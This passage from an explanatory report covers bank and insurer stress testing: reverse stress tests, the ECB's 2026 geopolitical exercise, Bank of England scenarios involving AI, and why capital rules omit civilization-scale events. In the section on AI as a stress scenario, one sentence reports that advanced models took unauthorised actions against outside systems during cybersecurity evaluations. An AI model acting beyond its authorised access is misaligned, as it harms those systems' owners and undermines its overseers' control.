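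However, the simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, and real data might not. The main assumption is that the pattern in the observed tail continues further out. Losses from a dyke that holds back every flood up to five metres and then breaks would violate it. Stretching also cannot create a new kind of loss. If an insurer has never lost anything on cyberattacks, each of its observations contains a zero for them, which stays zero however large s is.

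### Why unprecedented events score as implausible

Breuer and colleagues argue that their search overcomes the bias towards history because it covers every scenario within the limit, whether or not it has happened. This holds for new combinations of familiar factors, such as a rising franc during a recession. But they use historical data to estimate the averages, standard deviations and correlations that determine which scenarios are within the limit.

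A plausibility limit based on past variation can exclude events that later happen. In April 2020, the US unemployment rate rose by about ten percentage points in a month. Earlier monthly changes, going back to the late 1940s, had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the increase was roughly 50 standard deviations. Any workable limit set in 2019 would have excluded it.

Once an extreme event has happened, it becomes part of the data, and the distance measure then rates it as more plausible, regardless of how likely it is to happen again. Suppose a variable has had a standard deviation of 1 over 80 quarters and then moves by 10. Before the shock, a move of that size had a distance of 10. After the analyst adds the new quarter and re-estimates the model, the distance is only about 6.6. However large the shock, its distance could not exceed 8.9 once it was one of the 81 observations.

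As with insurers' short records of survival, an event's absence from the data is weak evidence that it is unlikely. If an event has not happened in the 25 years of data used for the ECB's growth-at-risk estimates, its yearly probability could still be as high as 11% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A normal distribution fitted to the same data might put that probability at one in billions.

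The ECB's divergence metric cannot score some events directly, because it covers eight economic and financial variables, none of which represents deaths, power cuts or the loss of payment records. An analyst can include a pandemic only by guessing its effect on GDP, unemployment and prices. The resulting score applies to those guesses and does not measure how likely the pandemic is. If an event stopped banks from operating or governments from collecting statistics, the variables might not have meaningful values.

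A model that fits past data better can produce fewer extreme outcomes. In *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026) fed 10,000 combinations of financial shocks into models of the euro area economy and looked for severe recessions with falling prices or high inflation. Their small model produced 864 such outcomes, their medium one 16 and their large one none, although the larger models fitted past data better. The results show that a good fit is not a reason to trust a model that rules out extreme outcomes. They do not prove that the small model is right, since a poor fit also makes forecasts more scattered.

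### What judgement can add, and what it costs

Experts can supplement a model by writing a narrative about an event that has never happened and choosing shocks to match. They can also adjust the model's probabilities. In *Scenario design for macrofinancial stress testing*, De Meo compares the Mahalanobis distance with entropy pooling, which changes the probabilities only as much as needed to match an expert's view.

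Suppose a model generates 10,000 equally likely scenarios, and GDP falls by more than 8% in 20 of them, so such a fall has a probability of 0.2%. An expert who knows about a new virus puts the probability at 5%. Entropy pooling raises the probability of each of the 20 scenarios from 0.01% to 0.25% and slightly lowers the probability of each of the others. A severe recession then counts as plausible, as do the changes in share prices and interest rates that accompany it in the model.

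De Meo finds that the approach can select a suitable scenario just before a rare event such as the Covid-19 pandemic, and that subjective views could help bring unprecedented events into the plausible range. But the test was done after the pandemic, so it cannot show that experts would have held the right views in 2019. The method also relies on reweighting existing scenarios, so if GDP had fallen by more than 8% in none of the 10,000, the expert's 5% could not be applied.

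Judgement is also hard to check. If one expert puts the probability of an unprecedented event at 5% and another at 0.05%, past data cannot show who is right. Kwakkel and colleagues note that the choice of narrative scenarios depends partly on judgement and that the range of possibilities they cover is poorly defined. A bank that wants a mild test can pick the expert with the lower estimate, much as senior managers dismissed harsh scenarios before 2008.

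The statistical measures also require judgement, though the judgement is easier to overlook. Someone has to choose the variables, the years of data, the shape of the tail and the limit. For the loans in francs, raising the limit from 4 to 6 turned a profit into a ruinous loss, and the data did not show which limit was right.

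## Reverse and exploratory stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from a loss and looks for the most likely scenario that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts from a scenario and calculates the loss. The Basel Committee's 2009 principles asked banks to run reverse stress tests to uncover hidden risks and how risks interact. Breuer and colleagues searched in the opposite direction, limiting how far a scenario could be from an average year and looking for the largest loss within that limit.

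### The likeliest way to lose a given amount

Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, set out the calculation for a bank that lends to companies. A scenario s has two parts. The first, g, is the rise in geopolitical risk above today's level, which a bank could measure with an index that counts newspaper articles about wars, military tensions and terrorism. The second, x, lists economic changes such as a fall in GDP. R(s) is the bank's CET1 ratio after the scenario, and R* is the ratio at which the bank counts as being in severe distress. The reverse stress test is then

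choose s to maximise f(s), subject to R(s) ≤ R* and g > 0,

where f(s) is the scenario's probability density, estimated from past data.

Most of the modelling goes into R(s). Each shock changes a company's odds of default according to

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + βx + δg,

where β and δ depend on the company's sector. Suppose GDP falls by 2.25 standard deviations and geopolitical risk rises by 1.5. With β = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, a company's chance of default rises from 1% to 5%. The bank also recovers less from each borrower that defaults. Its CET1 ratio falls for two reasons, because losses reduce its capital and because the remaining loans are riskier and carry higher risk weights.

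If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the most likely scenario is the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, explained in the previous section. In this invented example, a bank's CET1 ratio falls by 50 basis points for each standard deviation that geopolitical risk rises, and by 100 for each standard deviation that GDP falls. The correlation between the two shocks is 0.25. Every scenario in the table lowers the ratio by exactly 300 basis points.

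| Scenario | Rise in geopolitical risk (standard deviations) | Fall in GDP (standard deviations) | Squared distance | Density relative to the likeliest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6.0 | 100% |
| Mostly recession | 0.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 38% |
| Mostly geopolitical | 2.6 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 38% |
| Recession alone | 0 | 3 | 9.6 | 17% |
| Geopolitical shock alone | 6 | 0 | 38.4 | less than 0.0001% |

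The condition g > 0 excludes the recession on its own, since the test is meant to be about geopolitics.

A single scenario gives a bank's board little to discuss, so Hurlin and colleagues also define a set of near-optimal scenarios. With s* as the likeliest scenario and d as the distance, the set contains every scenario that breaches the limit, has g > 0 and satisfies

d(s)² ≤ d(s*)² + ε.

The user chooses ε. If ε is 2, the set includes all such scenarios whose density is at least e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the most likely scenario's density. In the example, the set then contains both the mostly recessionary scenario and the mostly geopolitical one. The set can split into separate regions when losses are not proportional to the shocks, for instance if many borrowers default only once the oil price passes a certain level.

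To avoid missing such regions, the method searches from many starting points. It also fixes geopolitical risk at several levels and, for each level, looks for the most likely economic conditions that would breach the limit. It then reduces the results to a short list, typically 5 to 12 scenarios, by starting with the most likely scenario and repeatedly adding the one that differs most from those already chosen.

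Each scenario's plausibility score counts all equally unusual years, even booms, as the probabilities in the previous section did. The most likely scenario in the table scores 5%, but this bank has only a 0.7% chance of losing 300 basis points or more, or about once in 140 years. Both figures assume a normal distribution. A Student's t distribution would change them, but the search would still select the same scenario.

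Two details of the framework need correcting before a bank could use it. First, Hurlin and colleagues set R* at 97% of the starting ratio and describe this as the counterpart of a 300-basis-point fall. For a bank that starts at 15%, it is a fall of only 45 basis points, to 14.55%, while a 300-point fall would take the ratio to 12%. Second, they subtract a high quantile of loan losses from capital, and that quantile is large even in a calm year. At the 99.9% level used in the Basel rules, a bank could breach the limit without any shock. Applying the framework to real data might have exposed both problems, but Hurlin and colleagues leave that to later work.

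### The ECB's 2026 exercise

The European Central Bank ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026 with 110 of the banks it supervises. Each bank had to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* reports that around 20% of the banks chose a larger fall. For the small bank in the first section, a fall of 300 basis points means losing about €1.35 million.

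The ECB based the 300-basis-point target on annual falls in capital in EU banking sectors over the last 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. The median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB calls 300 conservative but not excessively severe, which is fair, because half of the falls were larger than the median and some may well have exceeded 300.

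Banks could assume only the support that governments had already approved. This is a demanding rule, given how much public money helped banks' borrowers in 2020. Banks could, however, assume that central banks would change interest rates.

The ECB asked for the scenario that was most relevant and material to each bank, which need not be the likeliest. Its exercise was therefore looser than the optimization above, and it produced a wide range of stories. The most common trigger events were

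- military conflicts
- disruptions to supply chains, including energy supplies
- economic sanctions
- a loss of confidence in the economy
- political instability
- cyberattacks.

About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East that closes the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry oil out of the Persian Gulf. Other frequent choices were an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disputes between China and the United States, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait.

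In the banks' scenarios, the damage came mainly through ordinary lending, as borrowers defaulted or the bank earned less interest. Some banks described a recession and others stagflation, in which prices rise while the economy shrinks. Military conflicts were especially harmful to loans in agriculture, hotels and restaurants, and cyberattacks to loans in manufacturing and transport. Of the 110 banks, 86 listed cyberattacks among the operational disruptions they would face, and 57 ranked them first. But operational losses did not count towards the 300-basis-point target, so a bank could include a cyberattack only through effects such as defaults by its borrowers.

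The ECB found that most banks translated their scenarios into losses sensibly. But a few projected smaller loan losses in a crisis, others ignored the loans most exposed to the events they had described, and some assumed they would keep expanding during the downturn.

Several banks also lost a large part of their capital without a serious effect on their liquidity. The usual measure, the liquidity coverage ratio, compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it could lose in 30 days of stress, and the minimum is 100%. The median bank's ratio fell only from 186% to 163% over the year. That is hard to reconcile with past crises, in which depositors and lenders tended to withdraw money from banks that were losing capital.

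To limit the damage, 59% of the banks planned to suspend or cut dividends, 50% to reduce or stop new lending, 40% to sell loans or other assets, and 22% to issue shares or otherwise raise capital. Each plan might work for one bank in trouble, but a single bank could not easily see the problems that would arise if many banks did the same thing at once. If 44 banks all tried to sell loans in the same crisis, they would have trouble finding buyers, and if half of all banks stopped lending, the recession would get worse.

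**Implausible scenarios.** The shocks varied greatly in size, because some banks needed much harsher conditions than others to lose 300 basis points. According to the ECB, a scenario "beyond what is statistically plausible" could mean that a bank takes little risk, or that its models aren't sensitive enough to bad conditions. Suppose a bank's model shows a loss of only 20 basis points for each standard deviation that GDP falls. With no other shocks, GDP would have to fall by 15 standard deviations for the bank to lose 300 basis points. The bank may have very safe borrowers, or the model may be based on data from calm years in which few of them defaulted. The ECB uses the extreme scenario to learn about the bank and its models, not to judge whether the event could happen.

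In 2026, a real crisis in the Strait of Hormuz tested the banks' choices. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. The ECB had not asked for a forecast, and a bank that lends mostly to exporters could have good reasons to worry most about tariffs. But tariffs were also the obvious choice after new American ones shook financial markets in spring 2025. Banks that write their own scenarios can still choose last year's shock. A quarter of the banks did include Hormuz, which is better than if all had used a common scenario without it, but the ECB does not report how many of them chose it before the crisis began.

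The exercise did not change the ECB's capital guidance, the capital it expects banks to hold above their requirements. Serious flaws in a bank's stress testing could still affect its binding, bank-specific requirement. The ECB warns against comparing the 300 basis points with results from the EU-wide stress test, which uses stricter assumptions, such as that a bank's balance sheet stays the same size.

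### Exploratory tests

The Bank of England uses system-wide exploratory scenarios to study how many firms would react to a shock at once. Banks, insurers, funds and other investors report what they would do in the same hypothetical shock. The Bank then works out how those reactions would combine, for example how far prices would fall if everyone sold. In a second round, the firms respond to that result. No firm passes or fails, and the exercise does not set capital requirements.

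The first such exercise ended in November 2024. Robinson's *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* reports the exercise's warning that the market for corporate bonds in pounds could suffer "a jump to illiquidity" in an extreme shock, meaning that trading could dry up abruptly instead of getting gradually more expensive. A test of one firm would probably miss this, because each firm can assume that someone else will buy its bonds.

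The second exercise covers private markets, meaning company loans and stakes that do not trade on public exchanges. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) reported the plan in December 2025, soon after the collapse of First Brands, an American maker of car parts, and Tricolor, a car dealer and lender. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had said the two failures might be a warning of bigger problems.

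Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes the scenario, in which a global supply and geopolitical shock causes a deep recession and losses spread through private markets to asset managers, investors and banks. The Bank wants to know whether companies could still get credit. In October 2026 the first round was nearly finished, and the Bank expects to complete the exercise in 2027.

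An exploratory test gives supervisors more freedom than a test that sets capital requirements. Firms have less reason to oppose a harsh scenario if it cannot raise their requirements, and the Bank can include a risk without knowing how to measure it precisely. But the results do not automatically lead to action. If the exercise shows that the bond market would stop functioning, the Bank still has to either persuade firms to change their plans or write new rules.

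### AI as a stress scenario

Supervisors began to include AI in their scenarios as a threat to the value of investments. In the private markets exercise, AI companies lose value and AI development is held back. The danger to lenders has grown along with AI companies' borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If AI earns less than investors expect, the losses will fall on bondholders and banks as well as shareholders. Bailey said that "everybody's priced to be a winner," so investors may have paid too much for many of the firms even if the technology succeeds.

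A second concern is that AI agents could trade in herds. If many funds use agents built on similar models, the agents may interpret news the same way and sell the same assets within minutes. The falling prices could then prompt them to sell more. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined this possibility in November 2026, including how agents at different institutions might interact. Past market data are of limited use because they mostly record the decisions of people and simpler programs. A system-wide exercise could help, but only if firms can predict what their agents would do in conditions the agents have never encountered.

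Cyberattacks have become the most urgent concern. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that rapid advances in frontier AI, the most capable models, had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks that could spread across borders. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he urged firms in August to prepare for "more severe scenarios" in which many firms, or the technology they share, fail at the same time. By then, advanced models had taken unauthorised actions against outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute.

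According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England's 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving frontier AI. The Bank confirmed the plan in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026. The test will examine how individual institutions and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore services such as payments, and what the disruption could mean for financial stability. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

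In October 2026, an industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud computing provider. An exercise planned for December will test how the authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of security tests that imitate real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do.

AI could also feature in the next system-wide exploratory scenario. People familiar with the discussions said in October that AI-driven turmoil was one of several options and that the Bank had not decided, according to Claims Journal. Such an exercise could combine the three risks. For example, a cyberattack might cause AI shares to fall, and trading agents might then speed up the fall. Separate tests of valuations and operational resilience would miss that chain of events.

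### How extreme these tests can get

A reverse test makes it harder for managers to dismiss harsh scenarios as implausible, as many did before 2008. A manager who rejects one scenario for a loss of 300 basis points has to find another, because the test fixes the size of the loss in advance. The test can also include unprecedented events, as long as someone at the bank thinks of them and can estimate the losses they would cause.

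But a search for the most likely scenario always selects the mildest event that is bad enough. Hurlin and colleagues show that if a scenario overshoots the target, a slightly smaller version still breaches the limit and is more plausible, so the search selects the smaller one. A nuclear war would certainly cost a bank more than 300 basis points, but the search would never select it because a recession with some geopolitical tension is enough to cause that loss.

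Raising the target loss does not necessarily produce a different kind of event. If the target loss for the example bank were 600 basis points, the likeliest scenario would be a rise of 3 standard deviations in geopolitical risk and a fall of 4.5 standard deviations in GDP. Both shocks are exactly twice as large as before, but the scenario is otherwise the same. A different kind of event appears only if the model already contains a variable for it, or if a person adds it by hand.

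Exploratory tests are less restricted, since supervisors can choose any scenario and need not attach a probability to it. But the Bank of England has stayed close to the usual standard. It describes the shock in its private markets exercise as "severe but plausible", even though no capital requirement depends on it.

Both formats also measure harm only in financial terms. The ECB targets a loss of bank capital, so a war and a property crash count the same if each reduces capital by 300 basis points. The Bank of England looks more widely, at the supply of credit and at services such as payments. But if an AI-enabled attack shut down banks, hospitals and water supplies, a financial resilience test would count the damage to hospitals and water supplies only where it kept banks from operating or borrowers from repaying their loans.

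## Why civilization-scale events fall outside the capital rules

EU insurers and large banks don't have to hold capital specifically against a civilization-scale event, meaning one that would end or cripple organized society worldwide. This is mainly because they don't have to fund the losses, even from events they have modelled. To a lesser extent, it is because some such events have not been modelled and because dealing with them is partly outside a financial regulator's job.

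### Events that firms model but need not fund

Insurers' models can estimate losses much rarer than the 1-in-200-year loss. A typical catastrophe model simulates 10,000 or more possible years of storms and earthquakes, so an insurer can read its 1-in-1,000-year loss from the same output, although that figure is less reliable.

Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for insuring large and unusual risks, has worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model disasters that would cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output over five years. The scenarios include a cyberattack on a major payment system (*Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn*, 2023), a war that disrupts world trade (*Lloyd's geopolitical conflict scenario sees global economy exposed to $14.5tn loss*, 2024), and a pandemic with lockdowns and travel restrictions (*Lloyd's human pandemic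 scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn*, 2024).

| Scenario | Mildest version ($ trillion) | Probability-weighted average ($ trillion) | Most extreme version ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2.2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| Pandemic | 7.3 | 13.6 | 41.7 |
| Geopolitical conflict | 7.8 | 14.5 | 50 |

Lloyd's gives the three versions of the cyberattack probabilities of 3.32%, 0.5% and 0.12%. It labels them 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which is roughly right if the probabilities are yearly. But it also describes the probabilities as covering five years, which would make the return periods about 150, 1,000 and 4,200 years. If the labels are correct, the middle version is as rare as the loss that EU insurers must be able to survive. Based on the published averages, it would cost the world around $9 trillion.

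Insurers would pay only a small part of that. Customers worldwide spent just over $9 billion on cyber insurance in the year before the scenario came out, so most of the loss would fall on uninsured businesses. The scenarios also don't affect anyone's capital. Lloyd's says in its *Research methodology* that they neither replace nor inform the "Realistic Disaster Scenarios" that the firms running its syndicates have to work through.

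EU law separates modelling from capital in a similar way. Article 45 of Solvency II requires every insurer to assess its own risks, including those the standard formula leaves out, but specifies that this assessment does not serve to calculate a capital requirement. Article 34 also lets supervisors require tests of "possible events" in addition to the SCR calculation.

None of the three Lloyd's scenarios is civilization-scale. The most extreme version of the conflict would cost roughly 8% of world output over five years, a terrible loss that would still leave most of the economy working. Models of outright collapse are much less developed, but better models would do little to raise required capital. An insurer that added a 1-in-1,000-year collapse to its model might need only 3% more capital, as the arithmetic below shows.

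Neither Solvency II nor the Basel Committee's note on loan losses discusses civilization-scale events, so any explanation of why they are absent is partly an inference from how the rules work.

| Reason | In official texts | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The rules protect a firm's creditors | Solvency II puts policyholders first, and the Basel note refers to banks' debt holders | The rules take a functioning society for granted |
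| VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile | The 99.5% quantile, and the Basel Committee's refusal to base capital on the worst case | The end of civilization counts no more than a bankruptcy |
| There are no data | The words "quantifiable" and "plausible" | These words screen out unprecedented events |
| Capital could not pay | Nothing | The whole argument |
| Governments take over extreme losses | Laws that set triggers and caps | Capital rules can stop where they do because governments take over |

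### Whom the rules protect

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes bank capital as a buffer that protects a bank's debt holders against peak losses. Solvency II likewise focuses on protecting policyholders. Both groups have financial claims on a firm, and the protection is worth something only if they can spend the money afterwards. Because Solvency II treats the insurer as a going concern, it also assumes there will still be staff, customers and a currency that people accept.

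One objection is that regulators have to look beyond a firm's creditors. Insurance supervisors must also consider financial stability, and the amendments that apply from January 2027 give them powers to respond to sector-wide shocks, for example by restricting dividends.

The largest banks need extra capital because their failure would do more damage. The Federal Reserve explained in 2015 how it sets the amount. The Fed aims to make the expected loss to the economy, which is the probability that a bank fails times the damage its failure would do, the same for a giant bank as for an ordinary large one. If the giant bank's failure would do five times as much damage, it has to be one-fifth as likely to fail.

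Capital rules consider harm to people other than a bank's creditors, but only harm that the bank's failure causes. If a pandemic killed millions of people and also ruined a bank, the deaths would not affect the bank's capital requirement, because its failure would not have caused them. A central bank can assess how a pandemic would affect lending, but other authorities are responsible for closing airports, paying for vaccines and preventing nuclear war.

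### What the quantile leaves out

Suppose an insurer adds one new event to its model. The event has a yearly probability of 0.1%, is independent of the insurer's other risks and would cost far more than its capital. If L is the loss from the other risks, the probability that the total loss exceeds an amount x is

P(total > x) = 0.001 + 0.999 × P(L > x).

The SCR is the x at which this probability is 0.5%. Solving gives P(L > x) = 0.004/0.999, or about 0.4%, so the insurer needs enough capital for the 1-in-250-year loss on its other risks instead of the 1-in-200-year loss. The cost of the new event does not appear in the formula, provided it is larger than x.

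The next table applies this to an insurer with an SCR of €8 million, assuming its other losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero.

| Yearly probability of the new event | Capital if the event costs the insurer €1 billion (€ million) | Capital if the event ends civilization (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No such event | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.4% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.6% | about 1,000 | the largest loss the insurer could record |

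If the insurer's other losses had a fat tail, for example a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the 0.1% event would raise its capital requirement by 12%, to €8.9 million. For an insurer that uses the standard formula, the requirement would not rise at all, because the formula contains no such shock.

The last row shows that once the event's probability passes 0.5%, the VaR requirement jumps to the full cost, however large. To exclude civilization-scale events on these grounds, a regulator would have to be confident that their combined probability is below 0.5% a year, and past data cannot settle that.

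Critics of VaR, such as Boonen in *Solvency II Solvency Capital Requirement for Life Insurance Companies*, object that it ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. For a single insurer, this simplification is tolerable because shareholders lose everything whether the insurer misses its obligations by €1 million or €1 billion, though the larger shortfall is worse for policyholders.

### Expected shortfall and limited liability

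Expected shortfall, the measure Switzerland uses, depends on the size of the worst losses. But an insurer's recorded loss has an upper limit, because each policy pays only up to a stated amount.

Suppose the small insurer has €100 million of investments and has sold policies with limits that add up to €1 billion. The most it can record is the loss of all its investments plus the maximum claim on every policy, or €1.1 billion. With the assumptions of the table, its 99% expected shortfall is €8.3 million without the new event. If the event has a probability of 0.1% and causes the maximum loss, the figure rises to

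(0.1 × 1,100 + 0.9 × 8.4) / 1 = €118 million.

The Swiss measure would require 14 times as much capital as before, while VaR would require 3% more. But the insurer would need the same €118 million whether a disaster destroyed every building it insures and all its investments or killed everybody on Earth. Required capital rises with the size of the loss only up to the limit of the insurer's contracts.

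Shareholders have an even lower limit on their losses, because under limited liability they can lose only what they have invested in a company. This encourages people to invest in risky but useful businesses. It also means owners have little financial reason to prevent a disaster much larger than their company.

Suppose a company has €12 million of own funds and a 0.2% chance each year of causing €10 billion of damage. A safety measure that costs €1 million a year would halve that chance. Society would gain €10 million a year on average (0.1% of €10 billion), ten times the cost. The owners would gain only €12,000 (0.1% of €12 million), so they would have no financial reason to pay for the measure. Doubling the company's capital would raise their gain to only €24,000. They would need €1 billion at stake to break even.

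Lawyers and economists call a company "judgment-proof" if a court can order it to pay, say, €10 billion but cannot collect the money. Steven Shavell analysed the problem in the 1980s and saw it as a reason to impose safety rules in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. Capital requirements make owners more careful about losses that their capital could cover, but not much more careful about losses a thousand times larger.

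### Events without data

The words "quantifiable" in Solvency II and "plausible" in bank stress tests make it easy to leave out an event that has never happened, although neither term strictly requires data. Supervisors set the pandemic shock for life insurers using very little evidence, so what counts as quantifiable depends partly on how much uncertainty they will accept.

Which risks people consider insurable also changes over time. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) recall that people regarded insuring terrorism as a lost cause in the autumn of 2001. Today, the US Treasury describes a hypothetical attack every year, and most insurers that sell terrorism cover must estimate what it would cost them. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane loaded with fuel over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large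 cloud provider for up to a week.

The exercise shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an unprecedented event. But it does not produce a probability, which insurers need to calculate a 99.5% VaR, though not to run a stress test. Lloyd's recommends using scenarios when, as here, a risk is poorly understood or hard to quantify.

Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) against leaving out events simply because there are no data on them. He asked how much people should give up today for one more unit of consumption (goods and services) in an uncertain future. The answer depends on how much that unit would be worth in each possible future, weighted by probability.

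An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Under a common assumption, if consumption falls to a tenth of its current level, an extra unit becomes 100 times as valuable. Catastrophic futures therefore get a very large weight, which is offset only if their probability shrinks fast enough.

Weitzman argued that it may not. Even if the true distribution is normal, people have to estimate its spread from limited data. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect.

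| Consumption left | Value of one extra unit (today = 1) | Probability, fat tail | Value × probability | Probability, thin tail | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.000001 |

The first row accounts for almost all of the total with the thin tail, so an analyst can stop there. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one above it, so the total grows without limit as the analyst includes worse futures. Weitzman called the general result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything they have to make a catastrophic future slightly less poor.

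William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only if the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and if the probability falls slowly enough. He also found the conclusion absurd because it would apply to any tiny chance of disaster, yet societies do not spend all their income on stopping asteroids. Robert Pindyck added that once the value of an extra unit has an upper limit, a fat tail no longer guarantees a larger answer than a thin one. He noted that humanity faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each of them.

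These criticisms rule out an infinite answer. Weitzman accepted that there must be some limit, because extinction is a finite loss unless one assigns it infinite value. But the finite answer depends on where the limit is. With the fat tail, the total is 11 if the table stops at 1% of today's consumption and 111 if it stops at 0.1%. Neither economic data nor past disasters show which limit is right.

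The argument concerns how much a society should spend to avoid a catastrophe. An insurer owes only what its policies promise, so the argument does not imply that insurers need more capital. It does show that a lack of data is a bad reason for a government to treat a risk as zero. Even with a limit, the events an analyst leaves out can matter more than all the events in the model.

### When capital cannot pay

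Insurance moves resources from people a disaster has spared to people it has hit. After a storm in Denmark, a Danish insurer can sell German government bonds and pay Danish builders. For this to work, someone must want to buy the bonds, banks must be able to transfer the money, and builders must have materials. If the insurer refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it pay.

Even the standard formula's shock to share prices assumes that shares still have market prices. If organized society collapsed, the example insurer's bonds and shares would be claims on governments and companies that no longer functioned, so doubling its own funds from €12 million to €24 million would only give it more useless claims.

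Losses on this scale could be too large for reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to cover even if markets kept working. The broker Aon estimated the capital of the world's reinsurers at roughly $700 billion at the end of 2024, and the average loss in the Lloyd's pandemic scenario is almost twenty times that. Regulators could require more capital, but larger payouts after a worldwide disaster would only change who gets the remaining goods, without replacing lost harvests or factories.

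There may also be nobody left to claim. If all the customers of an insurer that sells only pensions died, its obligations would disappear and its net assets would rise on paper. If humanity went extinct, no amount of capital would compensate anyone.

The case against using capital for such events is therefore strong, but it has no bearing on whether governments should tolerate the risk. Prevention matters more when no payment can compensate for a loss. Nuclear power already works this way. Operators buy insurance against accidents, and a separate safety regulator sets rules for how they build and run reactors. Those rules are all the more necessary because insurance could never cover a meltdown.

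Capital can still help with smaller disasters that might lead to a larger one. If banks and insurers survive a severe cyberattack, people can keep buying food and paying wages while engineers restore other services. Financial firms should be resilient for this reason, but their resilience does not prevent the attack.

### Exclusions and state backstops

Insurers avoid many extreme losses by refusing to cover them. Most home and business policies exclude war and nuclear accidents. The insurer owes nothing for an excluded event, so it needs no capital to pay claims from it, although it would still lose money on its investments.

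Shipping companies and airlines can add war risk to their policies, as Lloyd's explains in its conflict scenario. This can cover a shipowner for a regional war, but standard war clauses end the cover automatically if war breaks out between any of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on exclusions in insurance products* (2022) warns that cover for systemic events may become unaffordable or unavailable, and that insurers may add explicit exclusions. EIOPA uses "systemic events" to mean shocks that cause broad disruption and a loss of trust and capital, then spread through the economy. An exclusion can keep an insurer solvent while leaving its customers unprotected, and the 99.5% standard measures only whether the insurer survives.

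Governments have taken over some of the risks that insurers reject. The table shows how three of these schemes work.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who pays | Cap | Above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program | The Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, and insured losses exceed $200 million in a year | Each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest. | $100 billion of insured losses a year | Neither insurers nor the government must pay. Congress decides. |
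| Pool Re (UK) | The Treasury certifies an act of terrorism | Insurers pay a first share, then Pool Re pays from its own fund and reinsurance | None | The Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it lacks |
| Price-Anderson Act (US) | A nuclear accident for which an operator is liable | The site's insurance pays $500 million, then all reactor operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor | About $16 billion | Congress has promised to act but has not committed a sum |

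**Terrorism in the United States.** Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in relevant premiums last year and now faces $1.2 billion of claims from a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million, which is 20% of those premiums. The government pays 80% of the remaining $1 billion, so the insurer pays $400 million in total. If total losses stay below a threshold, the Treasury must later recover money through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums.

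Modelled losses can be far larger than the cap. Carpenter and colleagues cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that causes losses of more than $240 billion. If the programme covered all of these losses, no one would be legally required to pay the $140 billion above the cap, and policyholders would receive on average about 42% of what they were owed. Congress could vote to pay more, but policyholders could not count on it.

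Private cover also depends on the law staying in force. TRIA lapsed for less than two weeks around the start of 2015. Senator Crapo's office says in *Crapo joins bipartisan group of lawmakers to introduce legislation* that terrorism exclusions insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, and cover became effectively unavailable nationwide. The office was arguing for an extension and had reason to stress the danger, but the automatic exclusions show how closely insurers tie their cover to the government's share.

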